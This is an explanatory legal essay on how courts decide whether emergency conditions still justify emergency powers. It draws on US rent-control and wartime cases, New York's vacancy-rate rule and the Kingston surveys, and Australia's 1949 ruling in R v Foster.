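# Judicial review of whether emergency conditions still exist

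## What a court is asked to decide when an emergency is said to be over

Most governments can take exceptional powers in an emergency, such as the power to requisition buildings, freeze rents, hold people without trial or rule by decree. In principle, they give these powers up when the danger passes. Eventually someone burdened by them (a landlord, a detainee, sometimes a state government) asks a court to rule that the danger has already passed. The US Supreme Court heard such a case over rent control in Washington in 1924, and judges in Australia, India, Israel, Colombia and Europe have since heard similar ones. A government that took central control of advanced AI for a period of acute danger could expect the same kind of lawsuit.

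### Declarations, conditions and triggers

The word "emergency" can refer to the declaration, which is the formal act that announces an emergency and activates the powers, or to the emergency conditions, which are the facts that are supposed to justify the declaration. The two usually start together but may not end together. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt suspended banking transactions across the United States for four days. According to Amanda Tyler's *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* (2023), his proclamation was still outstanding forty years later, when a Senate committee looked for old emergencies. Congress had set up the committee believing that one declaration was in force, but there were four, according to Glass's *Partisan Emergencies* (2025).

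A declaration can also end before the emergency does, since a legislature that has grown tired of the emergency may let the declaration lapse while people are still sick or homeless. Whether the conditions have ended can depend on the statute. In *Lee v. Madigan* (1959), which Tyler cites, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may treat the country as at war for one purpose and at peace for another.

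In a hypothetical case, a river bursts its levee and floods a state capital. The governor declares an emergency under a statute that lets him requisition buildings for homeless families "while a flood emergency exists", and he takes over a hotel. The water drains away in five weeks. In the third year, he is still renewing the declaration every six months and forty people still live in the hotel, although the city has counted 900 empty flats in a survey. State engineers have patched the levee but not rebuilt it, and they estimate a one in ten chance of another breach each spring. The hotel's owner sues, and her engineer puts the chance at one in two hundred.

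How much the judge has to decide depends on the termination trigger, meaning whatever ends the powers in law. If the powers expire on a fixed date, such as 30 June, the judge has almost nothing to decide except whether the governor renewed them in time and in the proper form. If they end on a defined event, such as the river having stood below four metres for thirty days, the judge may have to settle which gauge counts, but the legislature has already made the policy choice. If they last until an official ends them, the judge can easily check for a signature. The case is harder when there is no signature, because the owner must then show that the law obliges the governor to sign. It is harder still when the trigger is a legislative vote, since a judge can hardly order a legislature to vote. The court has to decide whether the flood emergency still exists only when a change in the facts is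 itself the trigger, because the powers then last as long as the emergency does, regardless of what anyone has signed.

Real statutes mix these approaches. Under the American National Emergencies Act, for instance, an emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress can vote to end it. The Act does not define "national emergency". In the flood statute, the difficult words are "while a flood emergency exists". The owner will argue that they set a condition a court can enforce, and the governor will argue that they describe something for him to judge.

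### Four ways to attack the same order

The owner's lawyer could argue that there was no emergency when the governor declared one, that the emergency has since ended, that taking a hotel is poorly suited to the emergency, or that the statute never gave the governor power over hotels. Judges and commentators often confuse these arguments, although their consequences differ. If there never was an emergency, the requisition was unlawful from its first day. If the emergency ended last spring, the owner's claim starts then. If the measure is poorly suited to the emergency, the governor may still be able to keep some of the rooms. If the statute does not cover hotels, the requisition was unlawful even if the flood was a real emergency.

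Judges are much more comfortable deciding whether a measure fits an emergency, or whether a statute authorizes it, than deciding whether the emergency still exists. In the Steel Seizure Case of 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it, so the justices did not have to decide whether the war had created a real emergency. In 2021 the Court ended a federal ban on evictions because the public health statute behind it did not give enough authority for the ban. Glass notes that COVID-19 had become less of a threat by then, and he suggests that judges may scrutinize a measure closely as an indirect way of acting on doubts that the emergency continues. If he is right, such rulings are awkward precedents, because the judges may have believed that an emergency had faded but did not state this as a holding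 or explain what evidence would have been enough.

### When American courts decline to answer

A government will often argue that the court should not answer at all. Lawyers call a matter justiciable when it is fit for a court to decide, and under the American political question doctrine some matters are not, because they belong to the elected branches. The leading statement of the doctrine comes from a case about something else. Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, and voters in its under-represented counties sued. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court, held that they could, and on the way he drew six factors out of the older cases. A political question may be present where:

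1. the text of the Constitution commits the issue to another branch;
2. there are no "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it;
3. a court could not decide it without first making a policy choice that is not for judges;
4. a court could not decide it without showing disrespect to another branch;
5. there is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made;
6. different answers from different branches could cause embarrassment.

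One factor is enough to make a case a political question, but only if it is inextricable from the case. Applying this rule still takes much judgment, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* says there is no precise test.

Brennan accepted that the Court had refused to review the political branches' decisions about when a war was over, as in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948). The main reason he gave was finality, because an emergency may call for prompt obedience. He added that the war power outlasts the fighting, since it includes the power to repair the damage. But deference, he wrote, "rests on reason, not habit", and he named two situations in which the reasons for it no longer apply. Finality may matter little, as with a rent control programme at the edge of the war effort, or there may be "clearly definable criteria" for a decision, which removes the barrier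 to review. He cited *Chastleton v. Sinclair*, the 1924 rent case in which the Court said that judges may ask whether the emergency behind a law still exists. However, he noted that even in a purely private lawsuit, judges may use the government's dates for a war so that the same dates apply to everyone.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in *Baker v. Carr*, thought that politicians decide questions of war and foreign affairs by political expediency, and that courts have no settled standard for judging those decisions. He considered this a more basic difficulty than the need for the government to speak with one voice.

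The flood looks like a good candidate for Brennan's exceptions. A court can count empty flats and check river levels, and a dispute over a hotel in the third year doesn't call for unhesitating obedience. *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020) challenged President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border, which he used to pay for a wall. As Glass reports, a federal trial court found three of the factors present: the subject touched national security and foreign policy, Congress had given no guidance on how dire a situation must be, and any test the judge invented would be a policy choice. The plaintiffs argued that this was ordinary statutory interpretation, but the court disagreed, contrasting "emergency" with "genocide", a charged word that does have a legal definition. This was one trial court's ruling on a new issue. The Supreme Court has dismissed only three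 cases as political questions since the 1930s, by the count that Glass cites, though lower courts use the doctrine more often.

### How hard the court looks

If the owner gets past that barrier, the standard of review (the test the court applies to the governor's decision) will probably determine whether she wins.

If the court does not review whether the emergency continues, the judge checks only that the governor signed the renewal, and the owner loses. The model for this approach is *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Mott, a New York militiaman, had ignored a call-up in the War of 1812, and officials seized his goods when he would not pay the fine. He won in state court, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the President alone decides whether an invasion threatens and that his decision is "conclusive upon all other persons".

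Under a good faith test, the judge asks whether the governor honestly believes the emergency continues. The owner needs proof of another motive, such as a memo about turning the hotel into state offices, and such proof is rare. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected as contrived an official's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, but Glass stresses that the record in that case was unusually full. The court in the border wall case declined to ask about motive.

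If the governor needs only a rational basis for saying the emergency continues, the court asks whether a sensible person could agree with him. A levee that has only been patched is reason enough. The judge does not choose between the one-in-ten and one-in-two-hundred figures, and the owner loses unless the state has rebuilt the levee and rehoused everybody.

The owner's prospects change if the court requires the governor's decision to be reasonable on the record. The judge reads the file the governor had when he last renewed the order, and checks whether he dealt with the 900 empty flats and explained why the risk of a future breach requires a hotel today. If his sixth order repeats his first word for word, he probably loses. But the owner wins only a new decision, and the governor may renew again with better reasons.

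American federal agencies face a test of this kind under the Administrative Procedure Act. LeClercq's *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* collected 51 lower court decisions on federal pandemic measures from September 2020 to July 2021 and found that judges blocked the measure in nearly 63% of them. An earlier study of appeals after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had put the figure at about 15%. The increase may reflect who was in office more than a change in how judges treat emergencies. Most of the pandemic measures came from the first Trump administration, whose agencies lost about 77% of their cases of every kind, by another count that LeClercq cites, so its emergency measures did slightly better than the rest of its work. LeClercq answers that early cases under President Biden continued the trend. In all these cases the judges were reviewing measures and procedures, and a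 ruling that an agency explained itself badly does not decide whether a pandemic is over.

Under the strictest standard, fresh fact-finding, the judge hears both engineers, looks at the survey and decides for herself whether a flood emergency exists. She must also decide whether "flood emergency" means the aftermath of the last flood or the risk of the next one, a question the evidence cannot settle.

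### For and against deference

Deference is the weight that a court gives to the government's own judgment, and the general case for it rests on expertise, speed and accountability. The state's engineers know more about levees than a judge does. A lawsuit takes months, and officials who fear one may spend their time perfecting paperwork. Voters can remove a governor who clings to power, but usually not a federal judge. LeClercq, who sets out much of this case before attacking it, adds coherence as a reason, since courts hearing similar suits may give different answers. Another worry is that the government will ignore a court that rules against it in a crisis. President Roosevelt reportedly said that he would have the captured Nazi saboteurs executed whatever the Supreme Court decided.

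LeClercq replies that a court deferring to an agency's expertise may be deferring to a politician, because presidents often dictate what agencies do in an emergency. She worked in the federal government during the pandemic and describes making policy for a president who changed his mind quickly and in public. Her argument seems right, but it supports checking whether experts made the decision and gives no reason to defer less when they did.

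Tyler's criticism is broader. She considers several approaches judges could take, including deferring, staying out altogether and treating pandemics differently from wars. She argues for what she calls business as usual, in which courts apply the same rights and the same scrutiny whether or not there is an emergency. Her best evidence is the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War, when the President and the Supreme Court each left it to the other to check the policy. Roosevelt's attorney general had told him that detaining citizens was unlawful, and later recalled that the President saw the constitutional question as one for the Court. The Court deferred to the military, relying on claims that government lawyers had reason to know were false. Tyler also doubts that stricter review brings disaster, since Truman could still have gone to Congress after the Steel Seizure ruling.

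Another attraction of business as usual is that a court protecting constitutional rights at full strength need not decide whether there is an emergency. Tyler gives reasons to avoid that question. She says that emergencies no longer have clear start and end points, and that judges disagree about them as much as anyone. During the pandemic, federal courts in one circuit granted 47.5% of prisoners' requests for compassionate release, while those in another granted 13.7%. But a court applying a statute that grants power only "while a flood emergency exists" must decide whether there is one, and her argument is less helpful in that case.

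Glass argues that judges can interpret "national emergency" because it is a phrase in a statute, and they interpret vague phrases all the time. The main American competition statute, for example, forbids every contract "in restraint of trade", and courts have spent more than a century working out what that means. Drawing on dictionaries and earlier scholarship, he says an emergency, in the ordinary sense, is sudden, limited in time and grave, and needs an immediate response. Judges would only rule out what is plainly not an emergency. He acknowledges risks, including partisan judges and litigants who shop for them, and would limit immediate, strict review to declarations that are both domestic and politically contested.

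Glass's definition suits the start of an emergency better than its end. A flood does not stay sudden, but it can remain grave and continue to require immediate action, so a court asked whether the emergency is over would have to rely on those two criteria alone. Glass recognizes the long-running, repeatedly extended emergency as a separate problem, but his proposal for strict review is not designed primarily to address it.

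### Whether deference should fade

The argument that a governor must act quickly weakens with time. In the first week he cannot write a careful order, and someone might die if a court demanded one. By the sixth renewal he has known the renewal date for half a year, so he has had time to prepare one. The legislature has also had time to act, so a ruling against him need not leave the state without the power to respond.

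Judges seem to defer less as an emergency goes on. Tyler finds that the Supreme Court's serious resistance to wartime presidents has, with few exceptions, come after the war, and she notes that one might reasonably defer at the start of a pandemic and stop once there are vaccines. Glass sees "deference-up-to-a-point" in the COVID-19 cases on religious services. The Court declined to block attendance limits in the spring of 2020 but was blocking them by the end of that year, and Justice Neil Gorsuch objected to a second calendar year under such rules. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the earlier and later decisions, so the passage of time is not the only explanation.

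A declaration's age can mislead a court, however. If the levee fails again a week before the hearing, the danger is new even though the declaration is three years old, and the governor deserves the latitude he had at the beginning. The argument for deference based on political accountability does not weaken steadily with time either. An election since the flood may have given voters a chance to object, but the forty residents and one hotel owner may be too few to affect it. The argument based on expertise weakens least. Time helps the owner only if it lets her gather her own evidence, and if the state will not let her engineer onto the levee, she is in about the same position in the third year as in the first.

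## Rent control in Washington and New York: housing emergencies tested by facts

*Chastleton v. Sinclair*, the 1924 case that Brennan cited as an exception to judicial reluctance, grew out of a housing shortage in Washington. The First World War had brought many people to the city, often to work for the government. In October 1919 Congress passed a two-year law that created a Rent Commission with the power to reduce unfair rents and let tenants stay after their leases ran out as long as they paid. Congress declared that the war had caused a rental emergency that endangered public health and hampered the government's work.

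A landlord named Hirsh soon challenged Washington's rent law. His tenant, Block, had agreed to leave by the end of 1919 and then refused to go. Block's lawyers argued that courts should accept Congress's declaration of an emergency if any possible set of facts could justify it. Hirsh's lawyer answered that a war does not suspend the constitutional limits on Congress. In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Block but did not go as far as his lawyers had asked. The Court gave the declaration "great respect" and added that common knowledge confirmed it. It also said that the shortage justified the regulation only while the shortage lasted, and that a temporary measure might be lawful where a permanent one was not.

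In August 1921, Congress extended the law to May 22, 1922, and on that day it declared that the emergency still existed and added two more years.

### What Holmes decided in *Chastleton*

In August 1922 the Rent Commission cut the rents at the Chastleton, a Washington apartment house, and backdated the cut to March. The building's new owners sued in October, arguing mainly that the emergency of 1919 had ended by 1922. The lower courts dismissed the case without hearing evidence because they thought *Block v. Hirsh* had settled it.

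Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, said that courts should respect what a legislature declares about present facts, but need not ignore "an obvious mistake" when the law is valid only if the declaration is true. A declaration about the future, he wrote, is "no more than prophecy". In May 1922 Congress could know how hard it was to find a flat that month, but it could only guess about 1924. A law that depends on an emergency may therefore stop operating when the emergency ends, even if it was valid when passed. Congress had set a fixed date for the law to expire, and Holmes in effect held that under the Constitution a change in the facts could also end it.

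He then asked whether the owners' claim was plausible. Everyone knew that the government now needed far fewer new employees, and an affidavit described so much new building that homes might have become easier to find. He added that if high living costs were about all that remained of wartime conditions, they would not justify the law by themselves. Holmes thus understood the emergency as a sudden influx of people into a city without enough homes, rather than expensive housing alone.

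In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the dismissal and sent the case back. Later accounts often overstate this result. The Court did not strike the law down or find that the emergency had ended by August 1922, the date of the order at issue. Holmes did write that if the only question were whether the law was in force that day, April 21, 1924, "we should be compelled to say that the law has ceased to operate", but the case did not raise that question. What everyone knew in 1924 could not show what the housing market had been like twenty months earlier, and according to the official summary, the justices wanted the trial court to gather and weigh the evidence about past dates.

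Justice Louis Brandeis agreed that the owners should win, but only because the Commission had never notified the mortgage holder from whom their title came, so its order could not bind the owners. He would not have decided the constitutional question because, he wrote, the Court by long practice avoids such questions when it can resolve a case on other grounds.

### How the Washington emergency ended

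Congress extended the law despite the Court's hint that the emergency had ended. The Congressional Record (1924) for April 28, a week after the decision, contains a proposed text declaring that the emergency "still exists and continues" and extending the law to May 1926. The Act that Congress passed on May 17 declared an emergency again but added only one year.

A tenant named Fink had asked the Commission to lower his rent, and it did so on May 2, eleven days after *Chastleton*. His landlord, Peck, disregarded the order and told him to leave for not paying the agreed rent. The District's Court of Appeals sided with Peck. Robb (1924), in *Peck v. Fink*, quoted Holmes's opinion at length and read it as a ruling that the emergency was over by April 21. He concluded that the May 2 order came too late and that the new extension had "no constitutional basis". If the emergency had not ended by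 then, he added, Congress could extend the law indefinitely and turn a temporary measure into a permanent one. The same court relied on *Peck* in *Whaley v. Norment*, where landlords had obtained an order barring the Commission from interfering with an eviction.

*Peck*, not *Chastleton*, was the case in which a court refused to apply the rent law because the emergency had ended. The reasoning is weak. Robb based his ruling on a remark by the Supreme Court, and neither court had heard any evidence about housing in the spring of 1924. He also gave no weight to Congress's new declaration about present facts, although Holmes had said that such declarations deserved respect. In his defence, a housing market is unlikely to tighten much in four weeks, so if the Supreme Court was right in April, Congress was probably wrong in May. But common knowledge is a poor guide to a shortage that eases gradually.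 A judge can know from it that the wartime crowds have gone home without knowing whether 3% or 7% of flats are empty, a difference that decides whether there is an emergency under New York's law.

### New York's 5% rule

New York's Emergency Tenant Protection Act of 1974 allows a town or city to regulate rents once its council has declared a housing emergency. The council can declare one for all rental housing or for a class of it, such as large old buildings, but only if no more than 5% of the homes covered are vacant. The law first applied to New York City and three suburban counties, and in 2019 the state legislature opened it to every municipality. The council doesn't have to declare an emergency when the vacancy rate is that low, since it must also consider the supply and condition of housing and the need for regulation.

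A court can use the same number to declare an emergency over. The New York Appellate Division (2007), the state's intermediate appeals court, heard a suit by building owners in Long Beach. It found that vacancies in buildings of 100 or more units had exceeded 5% for more than three months in early 2003, and it ordered a judgment declaring that the housing emergency "is at an end" for those buildings. Unlike Holmes, the judges did not have to decide what an emergency is. However, they ruled four years after the vacancies they relied on, and the housing market could have changed a good deal by then.

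Such endings are rare. The Real Deal's *Fans of Rent Control Fret as Kingston Housing Emergency Ends* (2025) observed that most of the state's housing emergencies have lasted for decades. New York City's vacancy rate was 4.54% in 2021 and 1.4% in 2023. A law that defines an emergency by scarcity allows one to last fifty years, though Robb thought an emergency that could be extended forever was a contradiction.

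### Kingston's first survey in court

Kingston, a Hudson Valley city of about 24,000 people, was the first place in upstate New York to use the 2019 law. The law could cover buildings with six or more units built before 1974. A survey of these buildings that the city commissioned in 2019 found a vacancy rate of 5.8%, too high to declare an emergency. After the pandemic changed the local market, the city's housing director, Bartek Starodaj, ran a new survey in 2022 and found a rate of 1.57%. The council declared an emergency that July, and a new rent board ordered a 15% cut in rents.

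Starodaj took his list of buildings from the city assessor and wrote to each owner by certified mail. The letter warned that the city would count a building as full if its owner did not answer. He then followed up with the owners of the largest buildings. Owners of only about 40% of the buildings responded, but those buildings held over 70% of the flats.

Landlords sued. They objected to the survey's low response rate, its focus on large buildings, its treatment of flats under renovation and its practice of counting buildings as full when the owners didn't respond. They also pointed out that it included a building that a fire had made uninhabitable. They offered their own survey, with a claimed response rate of 100% and a vacancy rate of 6.7%, according to Hudson Valley One's *State court upholds Kingston's declaration of a housing emergency* (2023), or 6.22%, according to Next City's *How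 Kingston Won A Rent Reduction*. The trial judge discounted the landlords' survey because owners had taken part expressly to fight rent control.

The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled unanimously for the city in June 2025. Halligan (2025), in *Matter of Hudson Val. Prop. Owners Assn. Inc. v. City of Kingston*, declined to presume that the vacancy finding was valid, because a city has no power to regulate rents without one. The finding must rest on a "reasonably reliable and relevant measure" of the actual vacancy rate for the class of housing concerned, and the challenger must show that it does not. The evidence need not be "unimpeachable", but the city must be able to explain its method and must not ignore obvious flaws that would distort the result. She considered the landlords' complaints mostly minor disputes about method, and the errors they had found did not push the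 rate above 5%.

Some arithmetic weakens what seems to be the landlords' best objection, which concerns the assumption about silent owners. Fewer than 30% of the flats were in buildings whose owners did not reply. If the other owners answered accurately, more than a tenth of those flats would have had to be empty for the true vacancy rate to exceed 5%. An owner with many empty flats also had a strong reason to reply, because his answer would help to defeat rent control.

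The landlords had asked the courts to declare that the vacancy rate was above 5%. The Court of Appeals reviewed the quality of the city's measurement without deciding what the rate was. This review was close to the test of reasonableness on the record.

Two neighbouring cities had lost similar cases in 2024, before the Court of Appeals set out this test. *Emergency vacancy study undone in Poughkeepsie* (Most, 2024) reported that trial judges rejected studies that had found vacancy rates of 3.93% in Newburgh and 3.96% in Poughkeepsie. The Newburgh judge went further than the Kingston courts. *Court Finds Newburgh's Adoption of ETPA Null and Void* (Landlord v. Tenant) reports that owners showed at a hearing that the true rate was above 5%, and that the judge declared the city's adoption of rent regulation void.

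### A better survey and a different answer

Kingston's council had promised to repeat the survey every three years. The City of Kingston (2025) published the next one less than two months after its victory in court, and it was better in several ways. Starodaj asked about a single date, March 27, 2025, because the Newburgh and Poughkeepsie rulings had shown the risk of letting each owner report vacancies as of the day he replied. He surveyed every building with 15 or more units and a random sample of smaller ones, and he asked for twelve months of rent records to check the answers. A 2023 amendment let the city fine owners up to $500 for refusing. Landlords had challenged the compulsory disclosure of rent records as a warrantless search but largely lost in the Second Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court. This time every owner in the sample of covered buildings responded.

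The survey found 44 vacancies in 625 flats, a rate of 7.04%. By the law's own test, the emergency seemed to be over for the covered buildings as a whole, although the result was close. If tenants had rented thirteen more of those flats, the rate would have been just under 5%. The survey gave its margin of error as about two percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from roughly 5% to 9%. The answer also depended on which buildings the city counted:

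| Kingston housing counted in 2025 | Flats | Vacancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Covered buildings with 6 to 14 units | 177 | 7.91% |
| Covered buildings with 15 to 22 units | 126 | 14.29% |
| Covered buildings with more than 22 units | 322 | 3.73% |
| All covered buildings in the sample | 625 | 7.04% |
| All responses, including subsidized and newer housing | 1,911 | 4.55% |

The council could have kept rent regulation for only the largest buildings, where the vacancy rate was still below 5%, and Mayor Steve Noble supported that option. In December 2025 the council instead voted unanimously to continue the emergency for all covered buildings, relying on the 4.55% figure as a citywide rate. Noble vetoed the resolution. He objected that the survey had not calculated a citywide rate and, according to Hudson Valley One (2025), wanted evidence for the council's claim that owners had deliberately given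 inaccurate answers. The council unanimously overrode his veto in January 2026 (Walter-Warner, 2026, *Kingston council overrides mayor's rent stabilization veto*).

The council's position looks weak under the test the Court of Appeals had just used to uphold its earlier declaration. That test requires a relevant measure of vacancies in the class of housing concerned, but about half the flats counted in the 4.55% figure are in subsidized or market-rate buildings outside the rent law. The pooled figure appeared only in the survey's footnotes, with a warning that the figures for those buildings might not be representative. The council can answer that the Act requires it to consider the supply of housing in general, but the 5% limit applies to each class of housing separately. Landlords have sued Kingston again over a vacancy study, according to the New York State Assembly's *Assemblymember Shrestha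 Comments on New Lawsuit Against City of Kingston's Rent Stabilization*.

With a numerical trigger, judges do not have to decide what kind of hardship counts as an emergency, a question Holmes had to answer from common knowledge. They still have to settle smaller disputes about which buildings to count, on which day, what "vacant" means and what to assume about people who do not reply. Judges can handle these, and in Newburgh and Long Beach the owners won. But when the vacancy rate is near 5%, a small choice of method can decide the case, and the officials who make that choice work for the government that wants to keep the power or give it up. Kingston's housing office published a figure that undercut its own city's rent programme, which suggests that it measured honestly, but the council then chose a different figure from the same document.

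The vacancy rate may also be the wrong measure of a housing emergency. Sarahana Shrestha, who represents the Kingston area in the State Assembly, called the 2025 process "absolute nonsense" because a vacancy rate misses much of the strain on tenants, as The Real Deal's *Kingston rent stabilization in danger again* (2025) reported. She is backing a bill that would let cities declare a housing emergency based on public data such as eviction and homelessness rates. The choice of indicator would matter in Kingston, where the measured vacancy rate rose from 1.57% to 7.04% between 2022 and 2025 while the number of people in homeless shelters in the surrounding county rose from 409 to 566.

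## The end of the Second World War in American and Australian courts

A court can't determine whether a war is over by survey, the way it can check for a housing shortage by counting empty flats. Fighting ended in 1945 when Germany and Japan surrendered, but peace treaties took years longer, and in the meantime the United States and Australia both kept some of their wartime rules. People burdened by those rules in each country went to court with much the same complaint, that the government was using war powers without a war. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the complaint twice in 1948. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, accepted it in June 1949.

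### War powers after the fighting stops

The American cases build on a First World War case, *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), in which distillers argued that a wartime ban on liquor had lost its justification because the armistice was a year old. The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that the war power includes the power to remedy the evils a war has caused, so it does not necessarily end when the fighting does. The Court then considered commonly known facts about the state of the country. There was no peace treaty, the government was still running the railways under its war powers, other war activities continued, and the nation's manpower had not returned to a peacetime footing. The Court was therefore "unable to conclude that the act has ceased to be valid", words it repeated in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948).

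Under this wording, a wartime law might stop being valid when the facts change, an idea that Holmes took further in *Chastleton* five years later. But the burden is on the challenger, because a court that is unsure leaves the law in force. Government control of the railways is also odd evidence of a continuing emergency. It was itself a use of the war power, so the government could justify one emergency measure by pointing to another it had not given up.

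In *Woods v. Miller* (1948), another rent case, the Supreme Court held that the war power allowed Congress to continue federal rent control after the Second World War. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but warned that war powers would never end if they lasted as long as the effects of a war. He voted to uphold the law on the narrower ground that the war itself was unfinished, because the country still had armies abroad and had not settled peace terms even with its allies. That ground would no longer apply once the armies came home and governments signed peace treaties.

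### *Ludecke v. Watkins*

Kurt Ludecke, a German, joined the Nazi party in 1933 and soon fell out with other members. The Nazis held him in a concentration camp for more than eight months before he escaped. He later moved to the United States and published the book *I Knew Hitler*. American officials arrested him the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor and interned him. In January 1946, eight months after Germany's surrender, the Attorney General ordered his deportation as a danger to public safety.

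The order relied on the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the President detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a "declared war" with it, or when its government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". Ludecke argued his own case before the Supreme Court in May 1948, while 530 other people under deportation orders waited for the result. One argument on his side was that the President's power had ended with the fighting.

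The Court ruled against Ludecke by five votes to four. Frankfurter (1948), in *Ludecke v. Watkins*, wrote for the majority that the Act leaves very little for courts to review. A judge may interpret the Act, decide whether it is constitutional, and check that there is a declared war and that the detainee is an enemy alien aged fourteen or over, but may not review whether the detainee is dangerous. Frankfurter also argued that the power to deport outlasts the fighting, because a government can hardly deport people to a country while at war with it, and the power would be nearly useless if it ended when the fighting did.

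Frankfurter wrote that a state of war can end by treaty, legislation or presidential proclamation, but that ending it is always "a political act". No one had yet ended the war with Germany in any of these ways. One suggestion was that Germany no longer had a government capable of signing a treaty, but Frankfurter replied that judges who acted on this would be doing the political branches' work. Oddly, a country that defeats its enemy more completely may have to wait longer for a treaty, and the war continues in law unless Congress or the President acts.

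Frankfurter left open whether a court could ever find that a war "merely formally kept alive" had in fact ended. He called the question "too fraught with gravity even to be adequately formulated" unless a case compelled an answer, and he thought this one did not. He quoted Jackson on the armies abroad. As in *Hamilton*, the use of one war power also helped to justify another, since Frankfurter noted that in May 1948 the President had taken control of transport systems under a statute that applied only "in time of war".

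Footnote 13 is the most useful part of the opinion for anyone drafting an emergency law. Frankfurter wrote that Congress can make a statute expire on "a day certain or a defined event", but when it makes a statute last as long as a war, it leaves the political branches to decide when the war is over. Legislators who want courts to enforce the end of a power should therefore specify a date or an event. The footnote doesn't quite fit with *Chastleton*, where the Court said that a change in the facts could end a law before the date Congress had set. One way to reconcile them is to read *Chastleton* as concerning the constitutional limits on Congress, and footnote 13 as concerning what Congress meant by its own words.

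Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with three others, called the continuing war with Germany "a pure fiction". The 1798 Act did not define when a declared war ends, so he looked for the danger Congress had in mind. The debates showed that the Act's supporters feared residents who might help an invading enemy. In 1948 no German in America could do that, because Germany had no army or government and the United States and its allies ruled it. Black also relied on events after the First World War. In January 1919 the Attorney General told Congress that he had no power to deport interned Germans once the fighting was over, and Congress passed a new law that allowed deportation only after a fair hearing.

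Frankfurter answered that the Attorney General had been inconsistent, and that the current Congress had voted money for deporting enemy aliens, which implied that it thought the power still existed. Black's history seems the better guide to the Act's purpose. It also weakens the majority's practical argument, because if the power had ended in 1945, the government could have asked Congress for a new law, as it did in 1919. Justice William Douglas wrote in a separate dissent that a country at war may need to arrest enemy aliens without delay, but that once a man is in custody, that danger has passed and there is time for a proper hearing. Even the appeals court judges who ruled against Ludecke suggested that the government might reconsider his case, since conditions had changed.

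### Australia's shrinking defence power

Australia's national parliament has only the powers that the constitution lists. Defence is one of them, while housing, wages and most other civilian matters belong mainly to the states. The defence power grows during a major war, because food, clothing, housing and industry all affect the fighting, and it shrinks again when the war ends. An Australian court can therefore ask whether each wartime rule still has a real connection with defence, without having to find that the war is over.

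At first the judges gave the government time. In *Australian Textiles Pty. Ltd. v. The Commonwealth* (1945), the High Court of Australia upheld rules on women's minimum pay that the government had amended just after the fighting stopped, to help soldiers return to civilian life. In *Sloan v. Pollard*, the court upheld an August 1947 order that restricted the sale of cream. The order carried out a wartime agreement to supply as much butter as possible, and the agreement had been a reasonable part of fighting the war. But according to the official summary of *Dawson v. The Commonwealth*, another case in the same court, a continuing state of war does not by itself keep a law valid once the law no longer has any relation to defence.

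The Australian Parliament wound down its wartime rules in stages. In 1946 it let many of them lapse and extended the rest for a year. It extended many of those again in 1947 and 1948. In *R v Foster* (1949), the High Court of Australia heard challenges to three sets of these rules together. The first set controlled the employment of women in certain jobs and let a tribunal fix their pay. A state bank challenged a pay ruling that Judge Foster had made in December 1948 and backdated to 1942. The second set rationed petrol, and the third let former servicemen apply to a magistrate for the right to live in an empty house.

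The lawyer defending the housing scheme made the best argument for keeping the rules. He said the Court had upheld nearly the same scheme in 1946, and the housing shortage was just as bad in 1949. If the problem, the purpose and the remedy had not changed, the passing of time should make no difference. The bank's lawyer, attacking the employment rules, accepted that the government needed a reasonable time to wind them up but thought three years was too long. He added that a problem does not become a defence matter just because a war caused it.

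In a joint judgment on June 6, 1949, the Court struck down the continuation of all three sets of rules. The judges said that a shortage of workers might well be a consequence of the war, but that this was not enough to support controls on women's employment. Because the effects of a war never wholly cease, a defence power that covered all of them would give Parliament permanent power over almost every part of civilian life. Jackson had raised the same concern, but the Australian court based its decision on it.

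The ruling treated the housing shortage as a real and continuing effect of the war, but not as a continuing emergency of the kind that justified central wartime control. It had become an ordinary problem, which the states could deal with under their ordinary powers. A government defending old emergency powers can usually show that some of the original harm remains, and *Foster* gives a reason why that may not be enough. It is hard to decide when a lasting harm stops being an emergency. The defence lawyer in the housing case called this a question of degree, and the Court gave no formula for answering it.

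### What happened to petrol rationing

After the decision, the black-market price of petrol coupons immediately fell to threepence, with no buyers, and drivers rushed to garages, most of which would sell each customer only two gallons, according to *Sensational High Court Decision Australia* (Chronicle, Levin, 1949).

The government then looked for another way to ration petrol, since the High Court had ruled only that the national parliament lacked the power, and the states still had it. The Otago Daily Times' *New South Wales Seeks to Control Petrol Rationing* (1949) reported that by late October every state except Victoria had handed its powers over petrol rationing to the national government, which had a new rationing bill before Parliament. A motor trade association in Queensland was already planning to challenge the new scheme in court. According to Historic Hansard's *House of Representatives*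 (1949), a member of parliament said in September that the opposition Liberals had distributed 20,000 leaflets in two Queensland by-elections, asking people to vote Liberal if they opposed the return of rationing. The Liberals and their allies won the national election that December.

The ruling left open whether Australia should ration petrol, but it forced the government to argue for rationing again, first to the state governments and then to the voters, instead of extending a wartime regulation for another year. This is one argument for letting courts end emergency powers. But drivers and garages had to cope with a sudden change that no official had planned, and five of the six state governments apparently still thought rationing was needed.

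### Why the answers differed

*Woods* is the closer American parallel to *Foster*. Both cases asked whether a national legislature could still use a war to justify controls on civilian life, and both involved housing. *Ludecke* depended mainly on the meaning of "declared war" in one old statute, and it concerned foreign citizens, over whom American courts usually allow the President more freedom.

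The American and Australian courts disagreed partly about what a court should do when it is unsure. In *Hamilton*, the American justices upheld the law because they could not conclude that it had lapsed. The Australian judges said that a court must strike down an extended wartime rule unless it can see "with reasonable clearness" how the extension serves defence, so the government would lose on mixed evidence that would let it win under the American approach.

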